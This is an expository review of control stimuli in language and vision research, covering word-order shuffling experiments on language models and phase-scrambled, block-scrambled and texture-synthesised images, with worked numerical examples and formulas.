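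The low-value version is a useful comparison because both kinds of scramble contain the sentence's own words, whereas the separate word lists had no function words. However, lowering the value both separates related words and breaks up common combinations. The result therefore fits Mollica and colleagues' view that the areas build phrases from related words, but it would also fit if the areas only responded to familiar combinations.

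Seven swaps may also have made no difference because readers mentally restored the original order. Readers are good at repairing small errors, and Mollica and colleagues cite evidence that this makes swapped words hard to spot when proofreading. If readers did repair the sentences, the areas could depend on word order and still respond fully.

### Shuffled context in language models

Shuffling experiments on language models usually measure predictions rather than single units. Researchers shuffle the earlier text and test whether the model assigns a lower probability to the true next token.

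In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Shuffling words locally made predictions worse only when the shuffled words were among the most recent 20 tokens. To check whether the models had stopped using the text beyond that point, the researchers also replaced distant text with an unrelated passage of the same length. The models used about 200 tokens of context in all, so word choice mattered about ten times as far back as local order did.

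*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports a similar test on transformers. It shuffles the first 256 tokens of a 512-token sequence and measures predictions for the rest. The shuffling hardly changes predictions for tokens more than 50 positions after the shuffled part.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, point out that a model's predictions may get worse on shuffled text because the text is unfamiliar, even if the lost word order held no useful information. They therefore trained a new model for each kind of shuffle, using the GPT-2 architecture and about 103 million words of Wikipedia.

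The models predicted tokens from up to 512 tokens of intact text, with another 512 tokens before that. This earlier part was intact, shuffled or absent. O'Connor and Andreas then calculated how much of the benefit of the earlier text disappeared when they shuffled it:

share lost = (loss with shuffled text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so lower is better. For example, if the loss is 3.00 with intact text, 3.10 without it and 3.04 with shuffled text, the share lost is (3.04 − 3.00) / (3.10 − 3.00) = 40%. In the table, "mid-range" covers the first 256 tokens after the altered text, and "long-range" covers the next 256.

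| What the researchers shuffled | Share lost, mid-range | Share lost, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, across the whole earlier text | 41% | 84% |
| Three-word blocks, across the whole earlier text | 31% | 50% |
| Whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Three-word blocks, within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words, within each three-word block | 14% | 41% |

The top three rows show how the loss changes with block size. At long range, keeping runs of three words intact reduces the loss from 84% to 50%, and keeping whole sentences intact reduces it to 14%. Much of the useful order in distant text is therefore within sentences, and some of it is in runs as short as three words. Topic explains only part of the long-range benefit, since 69% of it disappeared when O'Connor and Andreas replaced the earlier text with the 512 tokens that came before it in the same article.

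The paper's abstract lists shuffling words within sentences among the changes that remove less than 15% of the usable information, but the results section reports that this shuffle removes 55% at long range.

The 84% loss is compatible with the finding that order hardly matters more than 50 tokens back, because the two papers measure different things. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* measures the change in the predictions themselves, while O'Connor and Andreas measure a share of the benefit from distant text. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, by only about 4%, so shuffling can remove most of that benefit without changing the predictions much.

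O'Connor and Andreas repeated the experiment with a model trained on intact text, shuffling or deleting words only during testing. Small shuffles did limited harm in both versions of the experiment, but deleting words did far more harm to the model trained on intact text. When the models had trained with deletions, keeping only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of distant text slightly improved predictions. The researchers suspect that the shorter text gave the models fewer accidental details to memorise.

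These experiments don't measure the effect of grammar inside the sentence the model is predicting, because they always left the most recent text intact. The models are also small and old by current standards. Longer training and longer contexts could change how much a model uses the order of distant words, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

### Integration windows from single-word swaps

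Shuffling disturbs many words at once. A gentler method is to replace a single word and see how far the effect travels. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, did this with 600-word passages and the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They replaced a word with one of the five most probable alternatives in that context, so the text still read fairly naturally. For each unit, they then measured how much its activation changed at every later word:

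window(Δ) = average of |a(k + Δ) − a*(k + Δ)|

Here k is the position of the replaced word, Δ is the number of words after it, and a and a* are the activations before and after the replacement. Dividing by the change at Δ = 0 makes units comparable. A combination of two curves fitted the results best:

c × (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) × e^(−bΔ)

In this formula, a is a fitted constant, not an activation. The exponential part, governed by b, falls quickly towards zero, while the power-law part, governed by a, has a long tail. The value of c sets the balance between them.

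The windows grew longer in deeper layers. The median exponential decay rate, b, fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6, so one word after the replacement, the exponential part had dropped to about 1% of its starting value in layer 2 but only to about 50% in layer 6. The median power-law exponent, a, fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12, so nine words after the replacement, the power-law part was at about 10% of its starting value in layer 3 and 31% in layer 12. The weight of the power-law part, c, also rose, from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11.

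Later layers also responded to sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five twelve-word sentences without punctuation and found that replacing a word had less effect beyond the end of its sentence than distance alone would predict. This extra drop measured 0.003 in layer 1 and rose to 0.074 in layer 12. It also appeared at the edges of noun phrases and with sentences of 8 and 36 words, but was no larger at paragraph breaks than at other sentence breaks. LLaMA, which is larger, and RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, showed similar trends. An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows and no boundary effect, so the pattern comes from training, not from the network's design.

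Block shuffles are harder to interpret if a unit's window shrinks at the end of a phrase or sentence. The window then has no single length in words, and the unit's response depends on where the cuts between blocks fall. Moving the cuts while keeping the block size constant would reveal this dependence.

Word replacement measures how far back words affect a unit's activation, while shuffling measures how far back their order affects it. For example, a unit might add up the emotional tone of the last fifty words. Replacing any of those words could change its activation, so Skrill and Norman-Haignere's method would give it a long window, but shuffling them would leave the total unchanged. Khandelwal and colleagues' figures of 200 and 20 tokens suggest that the two distances can differ greatly.

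### When performance survives shuffling

Models can still do some tasks well on shuffled text, but this does not by itself show that they don't use word order. O'Connor and Andreas cite work by Pham and colleagues in which shuffling had a limited effect on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, report a similar result for questions about irony, white lies, indirect requests and other implied meanings. They shuffled the sentences or the words of short stories but left the instructions, final question and answer options intact. The three best models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, kept reasonable accuracy on most tasks.

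Metaphor was the exception. One item describes investors as squirrels collecting nuts, and shuffling its words makes it harder to tell who is being compared to what. When Hu and colleagues removed the story but left the speaker's remark intact, accuracy on metaphors fell relatively little, so word order within the remark may matter more than the surrounding story. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled versions, so it is unclear how much of the robustness to shuffling is specific to models.

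A model may succeed on shuffled text for at least three reasons. The task may not require word order, because a few of the words are enough to determine the answer. The model may not use order even where it would help. Or the model may infer the probable order from the words, much as a reader can turn "bone dog the the buried" into a sentence. In the third case, the model still depends on word order, even though the input does not supply it.

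A shuffled sentence is easier to reconstruct when the blocks are larger. Twelve different words have 479,001,600 possible orders, but four blocks of three have only 24. A curve that rises with block size may therefore reflect how easy the sentence is to restore rather than how many words a unit combines. Training on shuffled text doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the input familiar but also lets the model learn to unscramble it. O'Connor and Andreas's measure shows how much useful information a model can still extract after a shuffle, including any order it can recover, but not whether a model trained on ordinary text would use the original order.

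Reversible sentences offer a better test. "The lawyer phoned the doctor" and "the doctor phoned the lawyer" contain the same words and are about equally plausible. If a test uses both versions equally often and completely shuffles the words, no model can do better than 50% when asked who made the call. A model that does better on the intact sentences must be using their order. If it also does well on shuffled sentences with only one plausible reading, such as the one about the dog and the bone, it may be reconstructing the order or relying on which words go together. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by checking whether activations for the shuffled and intact versions become more alike in later layers.

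Shuffling gives more reliable evidence when researchers use it to check a test. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) re-examined a method in which researchers briefly trained LSTMs on 20 sentences that shared a structure, such as a particular type of relative clause. The models then assigned lower surprisal to new sentences with that structure than to sentences with other structures, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that the models represent syntax. Kodner and Gupta shuffled the words of the 20 training sentences and tested the models on intact ones. The difference in surprisal was smaller but still significant for six of the seven sentence types.

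Kodner and Gupta also ran the test on simple models that count sequences of up to four words and cannot represent hierarchical structure. These models also passed for six of the seven types. The LSTMs may still represent syntax, and the larger effect with intact sentences is consistent with that, but passing this test is not good evidence for it. Kodner and Gupta attribute the original result to similar vocabulary and familiar local word order. The original researchers had tried to avoid repeating words between training and test, but they had also made every sentence plausible, and words that suit one kind of sentence tend to resemble each other.

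## Phase-scrambled and block-scrambled images

Block scrambling an image is roughly like shuffling the words in a sentence, but phase scrambling has no close counterpart in text. Researchers treat the image as a sum of waves and shift each wave by a random amount, which removes far more than shuffling does.

### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The Fourier transform rewrites this grid as an exact sum of its mean brightness and many striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Each pattern has a spatial frequency (how many stripes fit across the image), an orientation, an amplitude (how strongly its light and dark stripes differ) and a phase (where the stripes lie).

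For example, the four-pixel row [4, 0, 0, 0] has one bright pixel followed by three black ones. It is the sum of a constant, a slow wave that completes one cycle over the row, and a fast wave that changes sign at every pixel. The last column shows the row after only the slow wave is shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

| Component | Original | Slow wave moved |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
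| Slow wave, amplitude 2 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0, −2, 0, 2 |
| Fast wave, amplitude 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Sum | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 2, 2 |

In each row, the values have a mean of 1 and their squares add up to 16. In the original, one pixel holds all of that energy. After the move, every pixel holds a quarter of it, and the bright spike is gone. One dark pixel still stands out only because the example is so small. Apart from changes of sign, four pixels have just one phase that can vary. An image of 300 × 300 pixels has nearly 45,000 such phases, which are very unlikely to line up by chance.

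### The algorithm

The Fourier transform returns complex numbers, whose size is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. For the pixels [4, 0, 0, 0] it returns 4, 4, 4, 4, and for [2, −2, 2, 2] it returns 4, 4i, 4, −4i, so all eight numbers have size 4. The slow wave occupies the second and fourth entries, whose phases must be equal and opposite for the pixels to be real. If a researcher changes the second entry of 4, 4, 4, 4 to 4i but leaves the fourth at 4, transforming back gives pixels with imaginary parts, such as 3 + i.

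Phase scrambling therefore needs random phases with this mirror symmetry. A convenient way to get them is to take them from an image of random noise, which has the symmetry because its pixels are real numbers:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the image and separate the amplitudes from the phases.
2. Take the transform of a noise image of the same size and keep only its phases.
3. Add these random phases to the original ones, or put them in their place.
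4. Combine the new phases with the original amplitudes and transform back.
5. Rescale the result so that every pixel falls within the range a screen can display.

With A for the amplitudes, φ for the original phases and ρ for the random ones, steps 3 and 4 amount to

scrambled image = F⁻¹[ A × e^(i(φ + ρ)) ]

where F⁻¹ is the inverse transform. *Localizing evoked and induced responses to faces using magnetoencephalography* describes the version that replaces the phases, and *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* the version that adds to them. For a single grey image the choice makes no difference, since any angle plus a completely random angle is completely random. It matters for film. The second study added one set of random phases to all 30 frames of each one-second segment, which scrambles every frame in the same way and preserves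 how each wave changes over time.

Some researchers randomise the phases and keep only the real part of the result, as in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*. This is harmless if the phases have the mirror symmetry. But if a program draws every phase independently, taking the real part weakens some waves more than others and halves their energy on average. In the faulty example above, taking the real part gives [3, −1, 1, 1], and the slow wave's amplitude drops from 2 to about 1.4.

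The fifth step also causes a problem because no screen can show a brightness of −2. Adding 2 to every pixel gives [4, 0, 4, 4] but raises the mean from 1 to 3. Larger images often need their range compressed too, which reduces contrast. The amplitudes therefore match exactly only before rescaling, so careful researchers apply the same shift and compression to the intact images.

### What survives and what disappears

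Up to that last step, phase scrambling preserves the mean brightness, the total contrast, and the amount of contrast at every spatial frequency and orientation. It destroys edges and contours, because an edge forms where waves of many frequencies pass from dark to light at the same place. It also destroys information about where things are in the picture. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, note that moving a whole picture sideways changes only its phases, not its amplitudes. In the four-pixel example, moving the slow wave by half a cycle gives [0, 0, 4, 0], the same spike two pixels along. The spike survives because both waves still peak at the same pixel.

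Oppenheim and Lim combined the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another, and the result looked like the one that supplied the phases. *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks* (2021) reports that replacing a picture's phases with random values ruins it completely, while replacing its amplitudes with random values only adds something like clouds. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) finds a similar reliance on phase inside networks that classify images.

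How much phase scrambling removes depends on the picture. *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020) compares a model trained on natural images with one trained on phase-scrambled images, testing both on 11 kinds of texture. The model trained on natural images did better on most of them, including aluminium foil, whose appearance depends on information that scrambling destroys. The two did about equally well on a few, such as wood, because wood grain consists mostly of spatial frequency and orientation, which scrambling preserves. A scrambled picture of wood still looks like wood, so using it as a control removes very little.

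Phase scrambling also changes the distribution of brightness values. Adding many waves with random phases tends to produce a bell-shaped distribution, so a picture made of black and white areas becomes mostly mid-grey. Researchers can restore the original distribution, but this alters the amplitudes.

### Grades of phase scrambling

The most obvious way to scramble an image partially is to mix each original phase with a random one:

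new phase = w × original phase + (1 − w) × random phase

The weight w runs from 1 for the intact image to 0 for full scrambling. *A temporal neural network model for object recognition* (2018) used a similar weighted sum of original and random phases to make faces and houses at ten noise levels. Because phases are angles, averaging them as ordinary numbers can give the wrong result. For example, 170° and −170° average to 0°, although both are 10° from 180°. At intermediate values of w, the new phases also tend to bunch around 0°, so the waves partly line up again and can add a false bright patch, usually in a corner. Averaging the phases as directions, like compass bearings, avoids both problems. *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence* uses one such method, called weighted mean phase. With either formula, equal steps in w may not produce equal changes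 in how recognisable the image is, so researchers have to measure recognisability separately.

Another way to keep some structure is to divide the image into a grid and scramble the phases inside each cell separately. If each cell keeps its own mean brightness and contrast, a coarse mosaic of the original remains. In *Patterns of response to scrambled scenes reveal the importance of visual properties*, Watson, Hartley and Andrews (2017) compared this local scrambling, on an 8 × 8 grid, with global scrambling of the whole image. They asked 18 people what kind of scene each picture showed, without giving a list of options. People were right for 98.3% of intact scenes, 20.2% of locally scrambled ones and 3.4% of globally scrambled ones.

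Local scrambling is especially useful for a single object on a plain background because it leaves blank cells blank, whereas global scrambling spreads the object's contrast over the whole frame, including areas that were blank in the original. However, local scrambling creates visible borders between the cells.

Band-limited phase scrambling randomises the phases of only the waves between two chosen spatial frequencies. Scrambling the high frequencies leaves a blurred but recognisable scene beneath fine noise, while scrambling the low frequencies leaves fine outlines over cloudy patches. The four-pixel example is a band-limited scramble because it shifts only the slow wave.

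A related design filters the image first. *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017) separated pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars into low, intermediate and high frequency bands, then added up to 50% phase noise. Filtering removes the other bands altogether, so the picture loses contrast as well as structure. It also rarely makes a clean cut. *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* gives a common low-pass filter, which multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency r by

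1 / (1 + (r / f)^(2n))

where f is the cut-off and n sets the steepness. A wave exactly at the cut-off keeps half its amplitude. With n = 2, a wave at twice the cut-off still keeps about 6%.

Fourier waves extend across the whole image, so global scrambling destroys location. Wavelets are short waves confined to one place, so altering them can leave each patch of contrast where it was. Koenig-Robert, VanRullen and Tsuchiya (2015), in *Semantic Wavelet-Induced Frequency-Tagging (SWIFT) Periodically Activates Category Selective Areas*, recorded how strongly each place in an image contained horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at each scale. They treated the three strengths as a three-dimensional vector and rotated it without changing its length. This changes the local orientation of contours but preserves the amount of contrast at each place and scale. Rotating every vector through full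 circles produced films in which a face or scene emerged briefly, dissolved and emerged again 200 frames later.

Koenig-Robert and colleagues measured how scrambled each frame was by averaging the difference between its wavelet values and those of the original, then converted the result to a scale from 100 (identical) to 0. In their scans of eight people, the earliest visual areas, V1 and V2, responded steadily throughout the films, while areas selective for faces or scenes responded each time a face or scene emerged. This is good evidence that the wavelet method holds early visual processing roughly constant, which phase scrambling often fails to do.

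### Shuffling tiles

Block scrambling cuts an image into square tiles and shuffles them. It is simpler than phase scrambling, and smaller tiles make it stronger. Every pixel keeps its value, so the distribution of brightness stays the same. Edges, corners and patches of texture survive if they fit inside a tile.

Cutting a square image N pixels wide into m × m tiles separates a share of (m − 1)/(N − 1) of its neighbouring pixel pairs. For an image 256 pixels wide, the shares are:

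| Number of tiles | Tile width in pixels | Neighbouring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 64 | 1.2% |
| 64 | 32 | 2.7% |
| 256 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 12.2% |

Even with 256 tiles, the number Koenig-Robert and colleagues used in a conventional localizer, 94% of neighbouring pixels stay together. A unit that takes input from only a few pixels would receive mostly the same material as before, but no tile would contain the whole of a 50-pixel-wide shape for a unit that responds to one.

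Shuffling an image's tiles puts a few new pairs of pixels side by side, and these can create false edges. A row of pixels that brightens smoothly, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8], has no edges, and each pixel differs from the next by 1. Cutting it into tiles of two and shuffling them might give [5, 6, 1, 2, 7, 8, 3, 4], which jumps by 5 at every border between tiles. In a photograph, these false edges are straight and either horizontal or vertical, so they add contrast at those orientations, and smaller tiles add more of them. The scrambled image can therefore have more contrast at those orientations than the intact one, which complicates subtracting the response to one from the response to the other.

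Freud, Culham and colleagues (2017), in *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, showed people objects at five levels of block scrambling. As scrambling increased, activity fell in object-responsive areas further along the visual system and rose at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins. The researchers attribute the rise to the extra edges and fine detail. Block scrambling also breaks continuous contours and makes it hard to tell an object from its background, which is partly why they ran a second experiment with smooth warps.

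| Property | Global phase scrambling | Phase scrambling within windows | Block scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at each frequency and orientation | Kept | Roughly kept | Altered by tile borders |
| Distribution of brightness | Changed | Changed | Kept |
| Edges and small parts | Lost | Lost | Kept inside tiles |
| Rough position of contrast | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| New borders | No | Yes | Yes |

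### What intact minus scrambled measures

If phase scrambling preserves only the spectrum (the amplitudes of all the waves), then subtracting the response to a scrambled image from the response to the intact one should leave the contribution of everything beyond the spectrum. This includes edges, closed outlines, regularities of texture, the arrangement of parts, and whole objects and their categories. A unit that responds to any sharp edge and a unit that responds only to dogs could both show a large difference, so the subtraction is a reasonable first test for sensitivity to image structure but a poor test for object recognition.

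Matching the spectrum does not guarantee a matched response to simple features either. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, scanned 21 people who saw bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes, either intact or scrambled within an 8 × 8 grid. V1, V2 and V3 all responded more strongly to the scrambled images, though the difference was smaller in V3. If the control changes activity at the first stages of processing, a difference at a later stage may partly reflect what those early stages passed on, so the assumption of pure insertion fails here too. The same paper describes earlier work with graded block scrambling, in which area V4 responded most to intermediate levels, a peak that comparing only intact and the most scrambled images would have missed.

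Scrambled images are often more useful for checking another contrast. Someone who finds a stronger response to faces than to other objects may wonder whether the two sets simply differ in spectrum. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* therefore includes phase-scrambled versions of both sets, with the expectation that the preference for faces will disappear. Writing F and O for the responses to faces and other objects, and a subscript s for their scrambled versions, the quantity of interest is

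(F − O) − (Fₛ − Oₛ)

This is the same kind of interaction as in the two-by-two design for text. It subtracts any preference the spectrum alone can produce, provided the unit responds to the spectrum the same way in both kinds of image.

### Category information in scrambled images

That check matters because the spectrum can reveal the category. City scenes, for example, tend to have a lot of horizontal and vertical contrast, and coasts have a horizon. Watson and colleagues measured this in their 180 scenes of cities, coasts, forests, interiors and mountains. They described each image by 2,048 numbers, which gave its energy at 8 orientations and 4 spatial frequencies in each of 64 windows. Images from the same category resembled each other more than images from different categories, even after global scrambling.

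The researchers also scanned 20 people and compared patterns of activity across two brain areas that respond more strongly to scenes. The patterns distinguished the categories of intact and locally scrambled scenes. The patterns for globally scrambled scenes did not reliably match one another within a category, but they did match the patterns for intact scenes of the same category. This seems odd, because the scrambled images should resemble each other at least as much as they resemble the intact ones. The most likely explanation is noise, since comparing scrambled scenes with each other involves two weak signals, while comparing them with intact scenes involves only one. People saw all the scrambled scenes before any intact ones, so they could not have been remembering the originals.

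Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, recorded electrical activity from 64 scalp electrodes while people viewed faces, bottles and houses for 400 milliseconds each. With intact images, the pattern of activity differed between categories from about 80 milliseconds after the image appeared until at least 800. With globally scrambled images, it differed only from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Patterns for intact and globally scrambled images of the same category resembled each other only from about 90 to 120 milliseconds. The spectrum seems to account for some of the early response to a category and little of the later response.

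People can sometimes use this information deliberately. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues (2021) showed 25 people faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects for 67 milliseconds at very low contrast. They set the contrast so that each person recognised the real images about half the time. They mixed four phase-scrambled images, one made from each category, in with the 20 real ones without telling the participants. After each image, people chose one of the four categories, guessing if necessary, and said whether they had seen something meaningful.

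They reported recognising 48% of the real images and 28% of the scrambled ones. The table shows how often they chose the right category, which for a scrambled image is the original's category. Chance is 25%.

| Image | Reported as recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.8% | 32.0% |
| Scrambled | 61.7% | 27.7% |

The 61.7% is surprisingly high for images that contain no objects, but it applies to a minority of trials. Averaging the two figures, weighted by how often people reported recognition, gives roughly 37% for scrambled images overall. The figures for scrambled images also exclude three people who reported recognising too few of them. Levinson and colleagues interpret the reports as genuine false perceptions, in which the brain tries to make sense of an uncertain image and features typical of a category influence what people see. That fits the data well, since mistaken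 button presses would not match the original category so often.

The main weakness is that the study used only one scrambled image per category, which most people saw 15 times. If the scrambled face contained a face-like smudge by chance, every viewer would have seen the same smudge. Testing more people can't rule this out, but making several scrambles of each original could. Having only four answers to choose from also helps explain why these people did so much better than Watson and colleagues' participants, who named only 3.4% of globally scrambled scenes correctly. A slight excess of vertical contrast may be enough for someone to choose "house" from a list of four, but hardly enough to make them think of a house unprompted.

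Researchers who need scrambled images with no category information can give every image the same amplitudes, averaged over the whole set, before randomising the phases. The scrambled images then differ only by chance. The intact images need the averaged amplitudes too, or the comparison between intact and scrambled images will include a difference in spectrum. Oppenheim and Lim's demonstrations suggest that most photographs remain recognisable with averaged amplitudes, but the averaging would remove much of what makes wood recognisable.

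## Texture-synthesised images

Texture synthesis makes a control that is less degraded than a phase-scrambled image but more degraded than the original photograph. Phase-scrambling a photograph of a dog on grass leaves a haze in which nothing looks like fur. Texture synthesis produces a new image with the same fur and grass in a different layout, usually with no recognisable dog. Researchers measure a list of statistics in the original, then start with an image of random noise and adjust it until its statistics match.

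The approach goes back to the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who conjectured that joint statistics of the pixels are enough to describe a visual texture. Nobody has a definitive list of the statistics that matter, so the designers of each method choose which to include. Starting from different noise gives a different image with the same statistics, so researchers can make several controls from one photograph and avoid the weakness of relying on just one, as Levinson and colleagues did with their scrambled face.

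### Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics

Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published an influential set of texture statistics in 2000. Their method passes an image through filters that resemble neurons in V1, each of which responds to contrast at one position, orientation and scale. It then measures marginal statistics, which describe one set of values at a time, such as the variance of the pixels. It also measures joint statistics, which describe how filter outputs vary together across neighbouring positions, orientations and scales.

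Suppose a fine filter gives the outputs [3, 0, −3, 0] along a row of four positions, and a coarse filter gives [2, 0, 2, 0]. Their energies (sums of squares) are 18 and 8. Multiplying the two rows position by position and adding the products gives 6 − 6 = 0, because the sign of an output depends on which side of an edge is lighter and the two fine outputs have opposite signs. Ignoring the signs gives a joint statistic of 6 + 6 = 12, which is above zero because fine and coarse contrast occur in the same places. If the fine outputs move one place to the right, to [0, 3, 0, −3], the energies are still 18 and 8 but the joint statistic falls to 0.

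Phase scrambling preserves an image's energy at each scale and orientation, but not the joint statistics, which describe how contrast at different scales coincides. An edge produces contrast at several scales in the same place, so noise adjusted to match the joint statistics as well tends to develop edges and blobs like those in the original.

*Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* uses both levels of matching. Imposing only the spectral statistics produces a "noise" image. Adding the higher-order joint statistics produces a "naturalistic" texture, which often looks much more like the photograph. Okada and Motoyoshi (2021) offer a way to think about this difference in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*. They describe an image by its ordinary spectrum and a second spectrum calculated from the energy of the filter outputs.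 When they kept both spectra and randomised the phases, the result looked similar to the original texture. Ordinary phase scrambling keeps only the first spectrum.

### The Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed filters with those of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. They also replaced the varied list of statistics with a single type. Each channel of a layer gives a map of activations, and for every pair of maps i and j they calculated

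G_ij = sum over positions k of F_ik × F_jk

where F_ik is the activation of map i at position k. The table of all these sums is called a Gram matrix.

Take two maps with four positions each, F₁ = [1, 0, 2, 0] and F₂ = [0, 1, 1, 0]:

- G₁₁ = 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5
- G₂₂ = 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- G₁₂ = 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2

Reordering the positions in both maps to 3, 1, 4, 2 gives [2, 1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 0, 1]. The Gram matrix entries are still 5, 2 and 2, because adding the same products in another order gives the same sum. The matrix therefore doesn't record where features occur, but it does record which ones occur together. If the first map stays in its original order and the second changes to [0, 1, 0, 1], G₁₁ and G₂₂ stay at 5 and 2 but G₁₂ drops to 0.

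To synthesise an image, Gatys and colleagues passed white noise through the network and compared its Gram matrices with those of the original. For a layer with N maps of M positions, the mismatch is

E = sum over i and j of (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² / (4N²M²)

where Ĝ comes from the new image. They added up the mismatches of the chosen layers, calculated how a small change to each pixel would alter the total, and changed the pixels to reduce it, repeating this many times.

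Most rearrangements of the values in the feature maps correspond to no possible image, because neighbouring units take input from overlapping patches of the image. This overlap is why a synthesised picture has coherent strands of fur rather than a random scatter of tiny features.

Texture synthesis still preserves some information about position. One of Gatys and colleagues' source images had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box appeared near the same corner in the synthesised textures. They traced this to channels that are active only along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads its input with zeros. An object that touches the frame may therefore keep some of its position information, which is a good reason to leave a margin around it.

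### Which layers to match, and over what area

Researchers can control how much structure survives by choosing how many layers to match. The table shows the five levels Gatys and colleagues used, each including all the layers before it. The patch widths follow from the sizes of VGG-19's filters. A layer with N maps contributes N(N + 1)/2 different entries, since G₁₂ and G₂₁ are equal.

| Highest layer matched | Width of patch seen by one unit, in pixels | Gram matrix entries matched in total |
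|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 3 | 2,080 |
| First pooling layer | 6 | 6,240 |
| Second pooling layer | 16 | 31,008 |
| Third pooling layer | 52 | 195,488 |
| Fourth pooling layer | 124 | 852,128 |

Matching only the first layer produces images that look much like noise with the original's spectrum. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produces versions of natural textures that are almost indistinguishable from the originals. A photograph of an object becomes a jumble of its parts, and the intact pieces get larger as more layers are matched. The method works less well on very regular structures such as brick walls.

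The largest set of statistics in the table has 852,128 entries, while a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains only 196,608 values. By counting alone, the statistics could be enough to determine the image completely. In practice, many of them are redundant. Gatys and colleagues got nearly the same quality from about 177,000 entries, and little worse from about 10,000. Even so, a synthesised image that partly restores the original object is a poor control, so researchers should check by asking people to name what they see.

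*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* built a control hierarchy from these levels, using 1,450 greyscale photographs and four textured versions of each. The first version matched one early layer of VGG-19, and each later version added a deeper layer to the match.

The other choice is which area to sum the products over. In the small example, the first two positions give entries of 1, 1 and 0, and the last two give 4, 1 and 2. Matching only the totals (5, 2 and 2) lets the strong activation of 2 end up anywhere, but matching each half separately keeps it in the right half. Using more, smaller regions preserves more of the layout, as in local phase scrambling.

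### Texforms

Texforms are control images that keep an object's coarse form as well as its texture. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* explains that Long and colleagues made them by applying a texture synthesis algorithm to pictures of animals and objects. Texforms lack clear contours and three-dimensional shape, and people cannot identify them at the level of "cat" or "chair". A texform of a cat is roughly a patch of fur-like texture about where the cat was.

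Texforms are useful for testing what causes a contrast between categories. Parts of the human visual system respond more strongly to animals than to objects, which might reflect something abstract about being alive or the fact that animals tend to be furry and rounded. When Long and colleagues showed people texforms, the areas that respond more strongly to animals had the same large-scale organisation as they did for recognisable pictures. Much of the difference in response therefore doesn't require recognising the animal.

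*Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* examined the question in monkeys. It trained decoders, programs that predict a category from neural activity, to tell animals from objects and large objects from small ones. In both brain areas and in every monkey, decoders trained on unaltered pictures performed above chance on texforms, and vice versa. The test pictures never included counterparts of the training pictures, so the decoders could not have succeeded by matching a texform to its original. Accuracy was lower when decoders were tested on the kind of picture they had not been trained on, so some of what they had learned was specific to one kind.

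Researchers have begun to use texforms on networks too, including Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*.

### Splitting the difference in two

Let I, T and P be a unit's mean responses to intact, texture-synthesised and phase-scrambled versions of the same photographs. Then

I − P = (I − T) + (T − P)

The first step, I − T, is meant to isolate the arrangement of features across the image. The second, T − P, is meant to isolate their joint statistics, such as which textures are present and which kinds of edge occur with them. For example, a unit that responds to fur anywhere in the image might give I = 10, T = 10 and P = 3, while a unit that responds strongly only to a whole dog might give 10, 3 and 3. I − P is 7 for both units, so only the texture condition distinguishes them.

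*Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* compares textures from a VGG network with scrambled images that have the same spectrum (T − P). In macaques, V2 neurons are sensitive to this difference, but neurons in V1, the earliest stage of cortical processing, largely are not. T − P can therefore help isolate visual processing beyond V1.

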